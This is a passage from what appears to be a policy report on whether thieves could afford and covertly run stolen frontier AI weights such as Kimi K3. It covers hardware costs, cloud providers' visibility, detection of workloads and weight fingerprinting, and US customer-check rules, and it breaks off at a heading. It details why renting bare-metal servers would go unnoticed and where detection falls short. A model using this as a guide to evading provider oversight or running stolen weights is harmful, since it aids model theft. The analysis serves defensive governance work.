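Hardware is unlikely to become cheap enough soon for most people to run a model as large as Kimi K3. A server that runs K3 at full speed costs $300,000 to $500,000. At rates of improvement measured over the past decade, that price would take 3.5 to 20 years to fall to $100,000, and it has probably been rising in 2026.

The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls much faster than the cost of running a particular model, because developers keep releasing small models that match the large ones of a year earlier. Those releases don't make a stolen model any easier to run. The newest models are also growing, so a thief who steals one next year may need more hardware than a thief who steals one today.

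### Computing power per dollar

Epoch AI divided the combined peak speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the amount buyers paid for them. After inflation, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a slower rate of 32% a year since the early 2010s, which is a doubling about every 2.5 years.

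Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nearly all of the recent gain came from new chips rather than discounts on old ones, as the price of an H100 fell only from $30,000 to $26,000 over the same period.

These figures are too optimistic for someone outside the big technology companies. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what they cost to make, a price outsiders cannot get. The series also stops at the end of 2025, before most of the price rises described below. And it measures computing speed, which largely determines the cost per token on a busy server, but the minimum number of chips needed to run one copy of the model depends on memory.

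### Memory per dollar

The price of memory has fallen much more slowly. The table combines each chip's memory with Epoch AI's prices, except in the last row, which uses Cyfuture Cloud's price of $53,000 for a B300. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300, which is nearly the same chip, cost 5.5 times as much as a P100 after inflation, or about $42,000.

| Chip | Year of price | Memory | Price | Memory per $1,000 |
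|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | 16 GB | $5,700 | 2.8 GB |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | $34,000 | 2.4 GB |
| Nvidia H100 | 2025 | 80 GB | $26,000 | 3.1 GB |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2025 | 288 GB | $42,000 | 6.9 GB |
| Nvidia B300 | 2026 | 288 GB | $53,000 | 5.4 GB |

Between the P100 and the H100, computation per dollar rose seventeenfold while memory per dollar fell slightly. Memory per dollar then nearly tripled by 2025. It seems to have slipped back in 2026, although the comparison between those two years is between an estimate of what large buyers paid and one seller's price. Memory per dollar has grown by about 7% a year over the whole decade and about 23% a year since 2022.

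Whole servers give a somewhat better rate. Nvidia's first AI server, the DGX-1, held eight P100s and cost about $129,000 in 2016, according to Blockworks' *Friday Charts*. It would have taken 18 of them, at a total of $2.3 million, to match the memory of one server with eight B300s, which now costs around $400,000. That is an improvement of 19% a year. (The comparison covers only memory. K3 would have run very slowly on 18 separate machines from 2016.)

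One reason for the gap is that chips gain speed faster than they gain memory. According to an article on the electronics site ALLPCB, memory capacity doubles about every four years and computing performance about every 2.3 years. Ordinary computer memory, known as DRAM, had stopped getting cheaper well before 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall* reports that the most common type of DRAM chip cost around $3 per gigabyte when it came out and about the same eight years later.

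### Rental prices fell until 2025, then rose

The first H100s rented for about $4.70 an hour, and the price passed $8 as new AI companies competed for them, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*. By October 2025, it had fallen to $1.70 on a one-year contract, but by March 2026 it had risen to $2.35. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), most observers had expected it to keep falling as Blackwell chips, which compute more cheaply, came into use.

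Rental prices rose more for chips with more memory. By late October, H200s cost about 160% more to rent than in January and B200s about 120% more, compared with 35% for H100s. The index provider Ornn recorded an even steeper rise for the B200. The investor Tunguz reports that Ornn's price rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, $6.75 in September and $8.92 in early December, nearly four times the March figure.

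SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand. AI agents use far more tokens than people chatting do. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to over $25 billion in one quarter, partly because of its coding agent. Image and video generators and hosts of open-weight models also needed chips.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens still appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

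Higher memory prices made the shortage worse. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, according to SemiAnalysis, and some cloud companies responded by delaying or cancelling new clusters. AI developers also renewed their contracts for older chips, which kept those chips off the market.

For a small renter, availability may have been a bigger problem than price. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had none left. Some large providers had also stopped renting out single servers, which is what a thief with one copy of K3 would want. During such a shortage, the hardware requirement can exclude someone who could afford to rent.

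### Why the price indices disagree

In mid-October 2026, the price of renting an H100 was $2.74 an hour on an index of completed rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The 32 H100s that K3 needs would cost $63,000 a month at the first price and $81,000 at the second.

The two figures describe different customers. SemiAnalysis explains that most of the market, by value, is privately negotiated contracts, often for a year or more. Advertised prices are for short rentals, and providers change them rarely, often only after contract prices have moved. Someone renting a server for a few days would pay close to the advertised price, so an index of completed rentals probably understates a thief's costs.

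Prices also swing a lot from month to month. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives Ornn's price for the H100 as $3.28 on 7 September, up 22% in a month. The mid-October figure of $2.74 is much lower, even though that index had risen 4.6% over the previous 30 days, so the exact price of the H100 is uncertain. Differences between indices are too small to explain the rise in prices for the newer chips.

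### What happened to memory prices

In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM makers earned 369% more than a year earlier while shipping only about 4% more memory, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. These figures imply that the average price rose to about four and a half times what it was a year earlier. DRAM that once cost 20 to 30 cents per gigabit now costs about $2, or $16 per gigabyte.

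This has especially raised the cost of the slow home machines described earlier. The contract price of a common DDR5 chip, which holds two gigabytes, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. The 780 chips needed to hold K3's file would have cost about $6,800 at the earlier price and would cost about $37,400 at the later one, not counting the rest of the machine.

Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM chips stacked next to the processor. Its price is harder to establish because the makers sell it under confidential contracts, so Stanford's public dataset, *Memory Prices*, relies on a few analysts' estimates. Memory's share of the cost is clearer. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of AI chipmakers' component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory of all kinds makes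 up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, and forecasts 68% for 2027.

TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest kind of HBM, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, the 2,304 gigabytes of memory in a server like the one K3 needs would cost the chipmaker between $55,000 and $101,000. A full-speed K3 server for $100,000 is therefore impossible or nearly so until HBM gets cheaper, even if computing power does.

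Forecasters disagree mainly about when prices will stop rising. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for ordinary DRAM add up to a further rise of 8% to 31% during 2027, while Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of that year. HBM prices may be rising faster. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reports that TrendForce predicts an increase of 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM in the last quarter of 2026, but 15% to 20% once HBM is included. Suppliers expect shortages into 2028, according to TechRadar, and almost nobody in the industry predicts a fall in prices.

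### When would a K3 server cost $100,000 or $10,000?

If value for money improves at a steady rate, the waiting time is:

years = log(price now ÷ target price) ÷ log(1 + yearly improvement)

If hardware performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, the price of the same performance falls tenfold in about 8.8 years. At 41% a year, it takes about 6.7 years. The table starts from a price of $400,000 in December 2026 and uses the rates given above.

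| Yearly improvement | What the rate measures | Time for a tenfold fall | Server costs $100,000 | Server costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Memory per dollar, chips, 2016–2026 | 34 years | 2047 | 2081 |
| 19% | Memory per dollar, servers, 2016–2026 | 13 years | 2034 | 2048 |
| 23% | Memory per dollar, chips, 2022–2026 | 11 years | 2033 | 2044 |
| 32% | Performance per dollar since the early 2010s | 8.3 years | 2031 | 2040 |
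| 49% | Performance per dollar, 2023–2025 | 5.8 years | 2030 | 2036 |

The memory rates are the better guide to the price of one copy. If the server's price falls by 23% or 19% a year, it would reach $100,000 in 2033 or 2034, but at 7% it would not do so until 2047. If prices stay flat until the end of 2028, every date in the table becomes about two years later. A starting price of $300,000 or $500,000 moves the dates in the 23% row only about a year earlier or later. The dates for $10,000 are much less reliable, because most of them extend a trend further into the future than the data go back.

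Someone who accepts low speeds can already run K3 on the cluster of 16 DGX Sparks for about $100,000, or on the MacBook for far less. These dates matter only to people who want full speed or many simultaneous requests.

A large supply of second-hand accelerators could bring the dates forward. Epoch AI found that developers stop using a leading chip to train frontier models about four years after its release, so the H100, released in 2022, should be nearing that point. But companies can still use old chips for inference. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis saw customers renewing H100 contracts, some until 2028, at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Owners who can still rent out their chips at those rates are unlikely to sell them cheaply.

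### The same ability on smaller machines

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, a combined index, and a site where people vote for the better of two answers. For example, LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

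GPT-4 gives an idea of how much hardware this saves. In June 2023, it scored 31% on the same questions. A year later, Google released Gemma 2, which scored 36% and also did slightly better in the public vote. Gemma 2 has 27 billion parameters, while GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion, so it needs one sixty-seventh of the memory at the same number of bits per parameter. At the memory rates in the table above, chips would take 20 to 62 years to improve by the same factor.

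Prices for hosted models have followed a similar trend. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. At the fastest rate in the table, hardware improvements alone would have taken nearly six years to cut the price tenfold.

In more recent data, models that fit on a gaming card still seem to trail the best models by roughly a year or less. Epoch AI (2026) combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, scored 144.9. Its 35 billion parameters take up about 18 gigabytes at four bits each, so it would fit on a card with 32 gigabytes. The first models in Epoch AI's data to score higher were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released ten months earlier. Given the margin of error on Qwen's score, the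 lag could be anywhere from about three months to more than a year. Epoch AI also tested the version that Alibaba hosts, which may differ from the one people can download.

Benchmarks probably overstate small models' abilities. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular tests, so the real lag may be longer. Small models also know fewer obscure facts, as Li's results showed.

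Google had to train a new model, Gemma 2, to get results similar to GPT-4's from a smaller model. Someone who had stolen GPT-4 in 2023 would have had a reason to switch to Gemma 2, but the stolen model would have been no easier to run. At four bits per parameter, GPT-4 would still take up 900 gigabytes.

A thief could try something similar by training a small model on the large one's answers, a method called distillation. DeepSeek did this with its own R1 model in January 2025. It trained Qwen2.5, a 32-billion-parameter model, on R1's output, which raised its score on GPQA Diamond from 47% to 62%. The thief would first have to run the stolen model enough to produce the training examples, so mainly people who already have the hardware could do this. But they could then share the small model, which would give people with only a gaming card some of the stolen model's ability.

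### How long a stolen model stays ahead

The hardware barrier matters much less once legal hosts offer a published model as good as the stolen one.

Estimates of how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones range from about three months to ten. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the first part of 2026, the gap was four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes an open model's score on another combined index and looks up when a closed model first reached it. By that method, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

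Other estimates of the lag are longer. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. The private benchmarks are probably more trustworthy, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity, one of the more worrying uses of a stolen model.

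Even when the lag is short, open models can be noticeably worse than the current best. When GLM-5.2 scored 51 on yaroslavvb's index, Claude Fable 5 scored 60. A thief who had just stolen the best closed model would have an advantage of that size until open models caught up.

Hardware prices change little in the months between the theft of a model and the appearance of a free equivalent. Value for money would improve by about 5% over three months at a rate of 23% a year, and by about 39% over ten months at 49% a year. Even a 39% improvement would only lower the price of a $400,000 server to about $290,000. In 2026, prices rose instead. Anyone who could not afford to run the model when it was stolen would therefore usually still be unable to afford it when a free equivalent appeared.

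The delay would be longer for a model with a dangerous ability that open developers had not reproduced or had chosen not to publish. Falling hardware prices would then let more people run the stolen file over a period of years.

### The newest models keep growing

Open-weight models have grown about fortyfold in three years, as the table shows. The last column is calculated from the number of parameters and the bits per parameter, except for the two Kimi models, where it is the size of the published file.

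| Model | Released | Parameters | Bits per parameter | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 70 billion | 16 | 140 GB |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 405 billion | 16 | 810 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 8 | 670 GB |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion | 4 | 590 GB |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,560 GB |

The files grew only elevenfold. They even shrank between 2024 and early 2026, because developers cut storage from 16 bits per parameter to four. Developers cannot repeat that reduction. Epoch AI sees little or no room for AI number formats to shrink below four to eight bits, and the two-bit versions of K3 lose quality. From now on, a model with twice as many parameters will need nearly twice as much memory.

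Other recent models are also very large. Three days after K3 was announced, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers large new models from the start of the year, including Arcee AI's Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, and Ant Group's Ling 2.5, with a trillion.

Server memory has also grown, from 640 gigabytes with eight H100s to 2,304 with eight B300s, which is why K3 still fits on one server. But the price of a top server has roughly tripled since the DGX-1, so a thief who wants the newest model has to buy or rent a more expensive machine than before, and possibly several.

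Models will not necessarily keep growing. Closed models apparently shrank in 2024 because developers wanted to serve them more cheaply, and developers have a similar reason to shrink them now because memory is expensive.

Suppose instead that files grow elevenfold again by the end of 2029, while memory per dollar improves by 23% a year. A server for K3 would then cost about $215,000, roughly half today's price. The hardware for the newest model would cost about $2.4 million.

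## What would a cloud company notice if a customer ran a stolen model?

A cloud company would probably notice very little. It knows who pays for a server, which chips the server contains and how long the customer keeps it, and it can measure power use and network traffic. It does not normally know which model the customer is running. To the company, a stolen model the size of Kimi K3 would look much like K3, which many customers run legally.

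### Renting a server with eight of the newest chips

Large clouds such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out accelerators alongside many other services. Specialised GPU clouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda mostly rent out AI servers. Individuals and small companies also rent out their own machines through marketplaces. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* covers about 40 providers of all kinds.

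*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) drew on the privacy policies of three large clouds and three specialised ones to describe the information such companies collect, which includes names, phone numbers, identity documents, card and bank details, tax numbers and the internet addresses customers connect from. A privacy policy lists what a company may collect, which is usually more than every new customer has to provide. Marketplaces can ask for much less, and some require only a verified email address and prepaid credit to rent a machine.

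At AWS, a new customer also needs permission to rent large servers. A guide on AWS re:Post, the company's help site, explains that each account has a quota and that customers must request an increase to exceed it. The independent site AWS Fundamentals lists a default quota of zero for advance bookings of one type of server with eight H200s. Jamison (2026), in *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant*, calls the request process "complex and error-prone" and a significant barrier for start-ups. A request gives AWS a reason to look at an unfamiliar customer, although quotas are not identity checks.

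AWS began renting out servers with eight B300 GPUs in November 2025. Customers could book one for a fixed period or commit to long-term spending, but had to contact an account manager to get one on demand, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available* (2025). Bookings cover one to 64 servers for up to six months and can start almost immediately, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions* (2024). By August 2026, AWS had B300 servers in six regions, including Oregon, Seoul and São Paulo (AWS, 2026). So a customer with an approved account can get the hardware for K3 without a long contract, if AWS has servers available.

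Most large specialised clouds prefer contracts of at least a year, according to SemiAnalysis, although Lambda and Runpod do a lot of short-term business. Smaller platforms may not keep the newest chips ready to use. Clarifai's *Supported Cloud Instances*, for example, lists B300s, B200s and H100s as requiring a reservation. In June 2026, the price-comparison site zerocloudbill listed 11 providers offering B300s by the hour. However, its prices were for single chips, and a provider with one free chip may not have eight linked ones.

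Marketplaces mainly offer smaller machines. *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* ranks offers from marketplaces and small clouds by the price of memory. On 3 December 2026, 18 of the 22 cheapest offers were for single cards. The largest of the 22 had eight gaming cards with 384 gigabytes of memory in total, a quarter of the size of K3's file.

### How the shortage changed renting

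The 2026 shortage affected short rentals most. SemiAnalysis divides the market into rentals of under three months, contracts of three months to about three years, and deals of four or five years, which AI developers use to secure tens of thousands of chips at once. Short rentals often use whatever capacity is left over. By March, on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and customers had booked all the new capacity due to come online until August or September.

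SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists "Sold Out" instead of an on-demand price for the H100 from February to April. Later in the year, attempts to start a B200 server at AWS without a reservation often failed for lack of capacity, according to an answer on AWS re:Post.

Some large providers also stopped renting single servers. Someone who wanted to run one copy of K3 would then have to rent more hardware than necessary or sign a longer contract. Contracts of three months or more typically require a 25% prepayment, or about $47,000 for three months of a B300 server at the price used earlier. These contracts also involve a salesperson, who may ask what the customer plans to do.

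But the shortage also made some users harder to identify. SemiAnalysis heard of renters who divided up their clusters and sublet the parts. The company that owns the chips then knows its own customer but may know nothing about the person using the chips.

### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues describe what cloud providers can see. The table applies their account to a customer who runs one copy of K3 on a B300 server.

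| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Yes, though customers can falsify some of it | A name, a means of payment and internet addresses |
| Chips and hours | Yes, for billing | Eight B300s for a day or a month |
| Traffic in and out | Yes, the volume | 1.56 terabytes arriving once, then small amounts of text |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | One server, busy when people use it |
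| Activity inside the chips | Sometimes | A pattern typical of inference |
| Code, weights and prompts | Normally not | Nothing |

The provider needs a record of chips and hours for billing, so the customer can do little to change it, but the record contains no information about the model.

Network traffic would reveal only slightly more. A B300 server handling 64 simultaneous requests at the rate Openzeka measured would send out about 8 kilobytes of plain text a second, roughly the data rate of a phone call. Copying the weights to the server would move far more data, but customers often move terabytes of training data or backups, and anyone who downloads K3 legally transfers a file of the same size.

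Providers don't usually look at the contents of a server. Heim and colleagues explain that companies promise not to access customers' data without permission unless they need to do so to keep the system working or the law requires it. On many servers, the provider runs software underneath the customer's, so it could in principle look. On a "bare-metal" server, the customer controls all the software and the provider controls little more than the network, so it is difficult for the provider even to measure chip activity.

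Companies that sell access to a model receive every prompt, unlike companies that only rent out servers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, while Google keeps them for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. Someone who runs stolen weights on a rented server avoids this monitoring.

On a marketplace, the machine's owner may be able to see more than a large cloud company would. The owner physically controls the machine, and there is usually no technical guarantee that they can't read a renter's files. A thief who rented such a machine would risk having the weights stolen again.

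### Encryption and confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and data travelling over a network. But the server has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, so they are normally readable in memory.

Confidential computing also protects the weights and prompts on the provider's servers. The chip creates an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the server's owner cannot access. Nvidia's H100 and B200 support this, according to Ansari. The provider could still see the account, the chips, the hours, the power use and the volume of traffic, but it could not read the weights or prompts. Heim and colleagues see this as an advantage for legitimate customers, because governments could not force a provider to hand over data it cannot read.

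The same technology could let customers prove some facts about their work without revealing the rest. The chip can sign a statement of what software it is running, and the provider can check that statement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes proposals to confirm details of a workload this way without access to the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial use. The methods would also need the customer's cooperation, so a provider would have to make the proof a condition of renting.

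### Would a stolen model stand out?

Providers expect customers to run models of K3's size on B300 servers. CoreWeave's *Specifications and availability for the B300 (InfiniBand) GPU instance* recommends the server for open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1. AWS advertises its own B300 server for models with trillions of parameters. Even a closed model with 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits each would need seven such servers, and an AWS customer can book 64 at once.

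A new customer with no business history might well attract attention by asking for seven of the newest servers, but the reason would be who they were, not the model they were running. A university or an established company making the same request would attract much less attention.

Some proposals would have cloud companies watch for unusually heavy inference. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) discusses requiring them to track customers whose inference uses more computation than the model's training did. It also questions whether this would work, since dangerous uses may not need an extraordinary amount of computation. K3's figures support that doubt. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so a B300 server running K3 for 64 people at once would take more than 8,000 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that US rules once used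 for training runs. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also calls it uncertain whether misuse would involve enough inference for a cloud company to notice.

Large training runs are much easier to recognise. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, nearly 1,900 times as many chips as one copy of K3 needs. Few customers could rent that many, so a provider could investigate each of them. The chips in a training run also work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and communicate little with the internet.

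Training also has a distinctive pattern of power use, with large peaks because the chips go through each step at the same time. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres that found only about 3% of power capacity was spare during training, compared with about 21% during inference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for one dominant training run, mixed in with smaller jobs, in the power use of a whole data centre. One server running a stolen model would be a tiny part of that total.

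### Telling one kind of work from another

Researchers have become good at recognising training from measurements that don't reveal a customer's data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work, such as rendering video, on nine types of GPU. A program that learned from these recordings distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

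The chip's readings pass through software that the machine's operator controls, so an outside inspector may not trust them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200. From five-second recordings, their program could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses similar measurements to check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared.

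None of this would expose a stolen model, because the provider would correctly classify the thief's server as running inference. Finding a stolen model would require features that distinguish it from other models, but Gargiulo and Kulp's method relies on features that many models share, which is why it works on unfamiliar ones.

WAVE is the closest thing to such a test. It distinguishes between families of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari report that its detailed measurements add 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. An hour of work would therefore take 13 to 54 hours, a delay no provider could impose on paying customers.

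Even a fast test of similar accuracy would produce too many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 customers run models of about K3's size and one of them has stolen weights. A test that was right 93% of the time would probably flag the thief, but also about 70 innocent customers. The provider would also need to know the stolen model's pattern, because an unfamiliar pattern could come from any of the many companies that run their own private models.

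Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that identifying a particular model was "currently not possible" without seeing the customer's code or data. The newer studies have made it easier to tell what type of work a customer is running, but they have not changed that conclusion.

Providers' records may be more useful after a theft than during one. If police or the model's developer identified a suspicious account, the provider could tell them who had paid for it, when and from where, and could cut off its access at once. Heim and colleagues call closing an account "highly feasible", but say that blocking a particular model on every account would require the provider to see what customers are running.

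### Fingerprints of stolen weights

If providers could look at customers' files, they could check them against a list of known stolen models. In a similar way, cloud companies already check the files customers store against a list of codes for known images of child sexual abuse, which laws in several places require them to report.

The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from every bit of a file. It almost never gives a false match, but changing a single bit produces a completely different code, so a hash would match only untouched copies. Even legitimate users of open-weight models routinely convert them to other formats, compress them or train them further.

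*Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (2024), a survey, describes other fingerprints, which are codes calculated from the weights so that similar models have similar codes. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) explains that such codes can stay the same after light changes to a model, such as further training or the removal of some parameters. But these methods were designed for image-recognition networks, and one relies on the developer having trained the network in a particular way.

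Some evidence suggests that the idea also works for language models. *GPUBreach* (2026), a paper on the security of accelerator memory, calculated the average, spread and share of zeros for the weights in each layer. Fine-tuned versions of a model matched the original with a similarity score above 0.99 (the maximum is 1), while different model families scored no more than about 0.3. The comparison covered a few families of small models, with around 7 or 8 billion parameters. A provider would have to distinguish a stolen model from thousands of others, including some from the same developer, and heavily altered copies could be harder to recognise.

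*LiteGuard* (2026) covers fingerprints based on a model's answers, which work much like the secret phrase described earlier. They could expose someone who offers a stolen model to the public, but not someone who keeps a rented server to themselves.

Someone would also have to hold the list of fingerprints. Developers could send fingerprints directly to cloud companies, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop models too, and a rival's fingerprint might reveal something about an unreleased model. Layer-by-layer statistics, for example, would show how many layers it has. An exact hash reveals almost nothing, but it is the easiest kind of fingerprint to defeat by accident because any change to the file changes the hash. A neutral organisation could hold the list and do the matching, but it would receive information about the files of every customer it checked. Developers would have to register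 their models before any theft, because they might not discover one for months.

A match would not prove theft either, because some closed models run legally in several companies' data centres. The list would therefore need to include every authorised copy and be kept up to date.

Scanning for stolen models would greatly reduce customers' privacy. To find one, providers would have to inspect the weights of all their customers, which for many AI companies are their most valuable secret. Customers would also have reason to fear that a scanner with access to memory could read prompts, medical records or anything else on the server. Confidential computing would block such a scanner.

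A less intrusive scanner would run the comparison inside the protected area and report only whether it found a match, so the provider would learn nothing else about the customer's files. But the customer would have to accept the scanner, and the provider would need proof that the scanner had checked the weights actually in use. Smaller providers and marketplaces would have to adopt the system too, or customers who objected could rent elsewhere.

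## Which rules make cloud companies check their customers, and whom do they miss?

The United States has no general rule that makes cloud companies verify who their customers are. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Its threshold is so high that a data centre could run 20 to 47 copies of Kimi K3 for such companies without needing a licence. The rule also does not apply to criminals from other countries.

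US companies must also refuse customers on the government's sanctions lists, so large cloud companies check new customers' names against those lists. This stops known offenders who use their own names.

### The 2024 proposal

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making US cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The proposal relied on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using American servers, and Joe Biden signed the second, on AI, in October 2023.

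Companies would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses. They would have had to verify the identities of the customer and the account's ultimate owners, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

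The identity checks would have applied to rentals of any size, so they would have covered a foreigner who rented one server for a day to run stolen weights. The reports would not have covered that person, because they concerned only training. Americans would have been exempt from the checks, although a company would have needed some way to tell which customers were American.

The department accepted comments until late April 2024 but had not issued a final version by January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order. Revoking it removed the basis for the reports on AI training. Trump's own order remained, so the department could still have gone ahead with the identity checks.

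Instead, the administration attached customer checks to particular chip sales. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that officials imposed many of these checks case by case or through agreements with other governments. The officials took the idea from Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the government never enforced.

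The most detailed checks apply to buyers in China. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider licences for exporting chips like the H200 to China. A condition in the Federal Register requires the buyer to have "rigorous" procedures to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the exporter must describe those procedures to the department and list any intended cloud customers in certain countries, including Belarus, China and Cuba. An American company that rents out the same chips in the United States has no equivalent duty.

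### Renting chips instead of buying them

Export controls restrict who can receive advanced chips. Since November 2023, anyone selling them to a company headquartered in China has needed a licence, even if the company takes delivery elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, confirms this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

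According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in a January 2009 opinion that export controls did not cover computing power supplied over the internet. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licence to buy a B300 server but could legally rent one from a nearby data centre.

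Chinese companies have used this option on a large scale. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, cited by Parekh, found that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. IAPS calculates that this would increase China's total supply of advanced AI computing by about 60%. At roughly 32 H100s per copy, it would be enough for about 21,000 copies of K3.

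### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a law to let BIS control rented chips as well as exported ones. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate's version was in committee when IAPS wrote its brief. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed the act as pending on 4 December.

The two versions differ in the services they cover, and the difference matters for stolen weights.

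| Type of service | What the customer does | Senate version | House version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Rents a server and controls the software on it | Yes | Yes |
| Platform | Uploads a model to a service that runs it | No | Yes |
| Software | Uses a model that someone else has set up | No | Apparently |

Either version would cover a thief who rented a bare server. IAPS wants the Senate to add platforms, with wording that covers services where customers "operate" a model as well as those where they train one. It is more cautious about adding software, because that would let the government restrict foreigners' access to ordinary American AI services. Commerce has already told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to foreign nationals, and IAPS says it is unclear whether existing law lets the department apply such an order to people who only use a model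 remotely.

The act would give BIS a power but would not require it to check anyone. The Senate version limits that power to the governments, companies and people of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea. That could cover a Russian ransomware gang, but not a similar gang in Brazil or Romania.

### What the November rule requires

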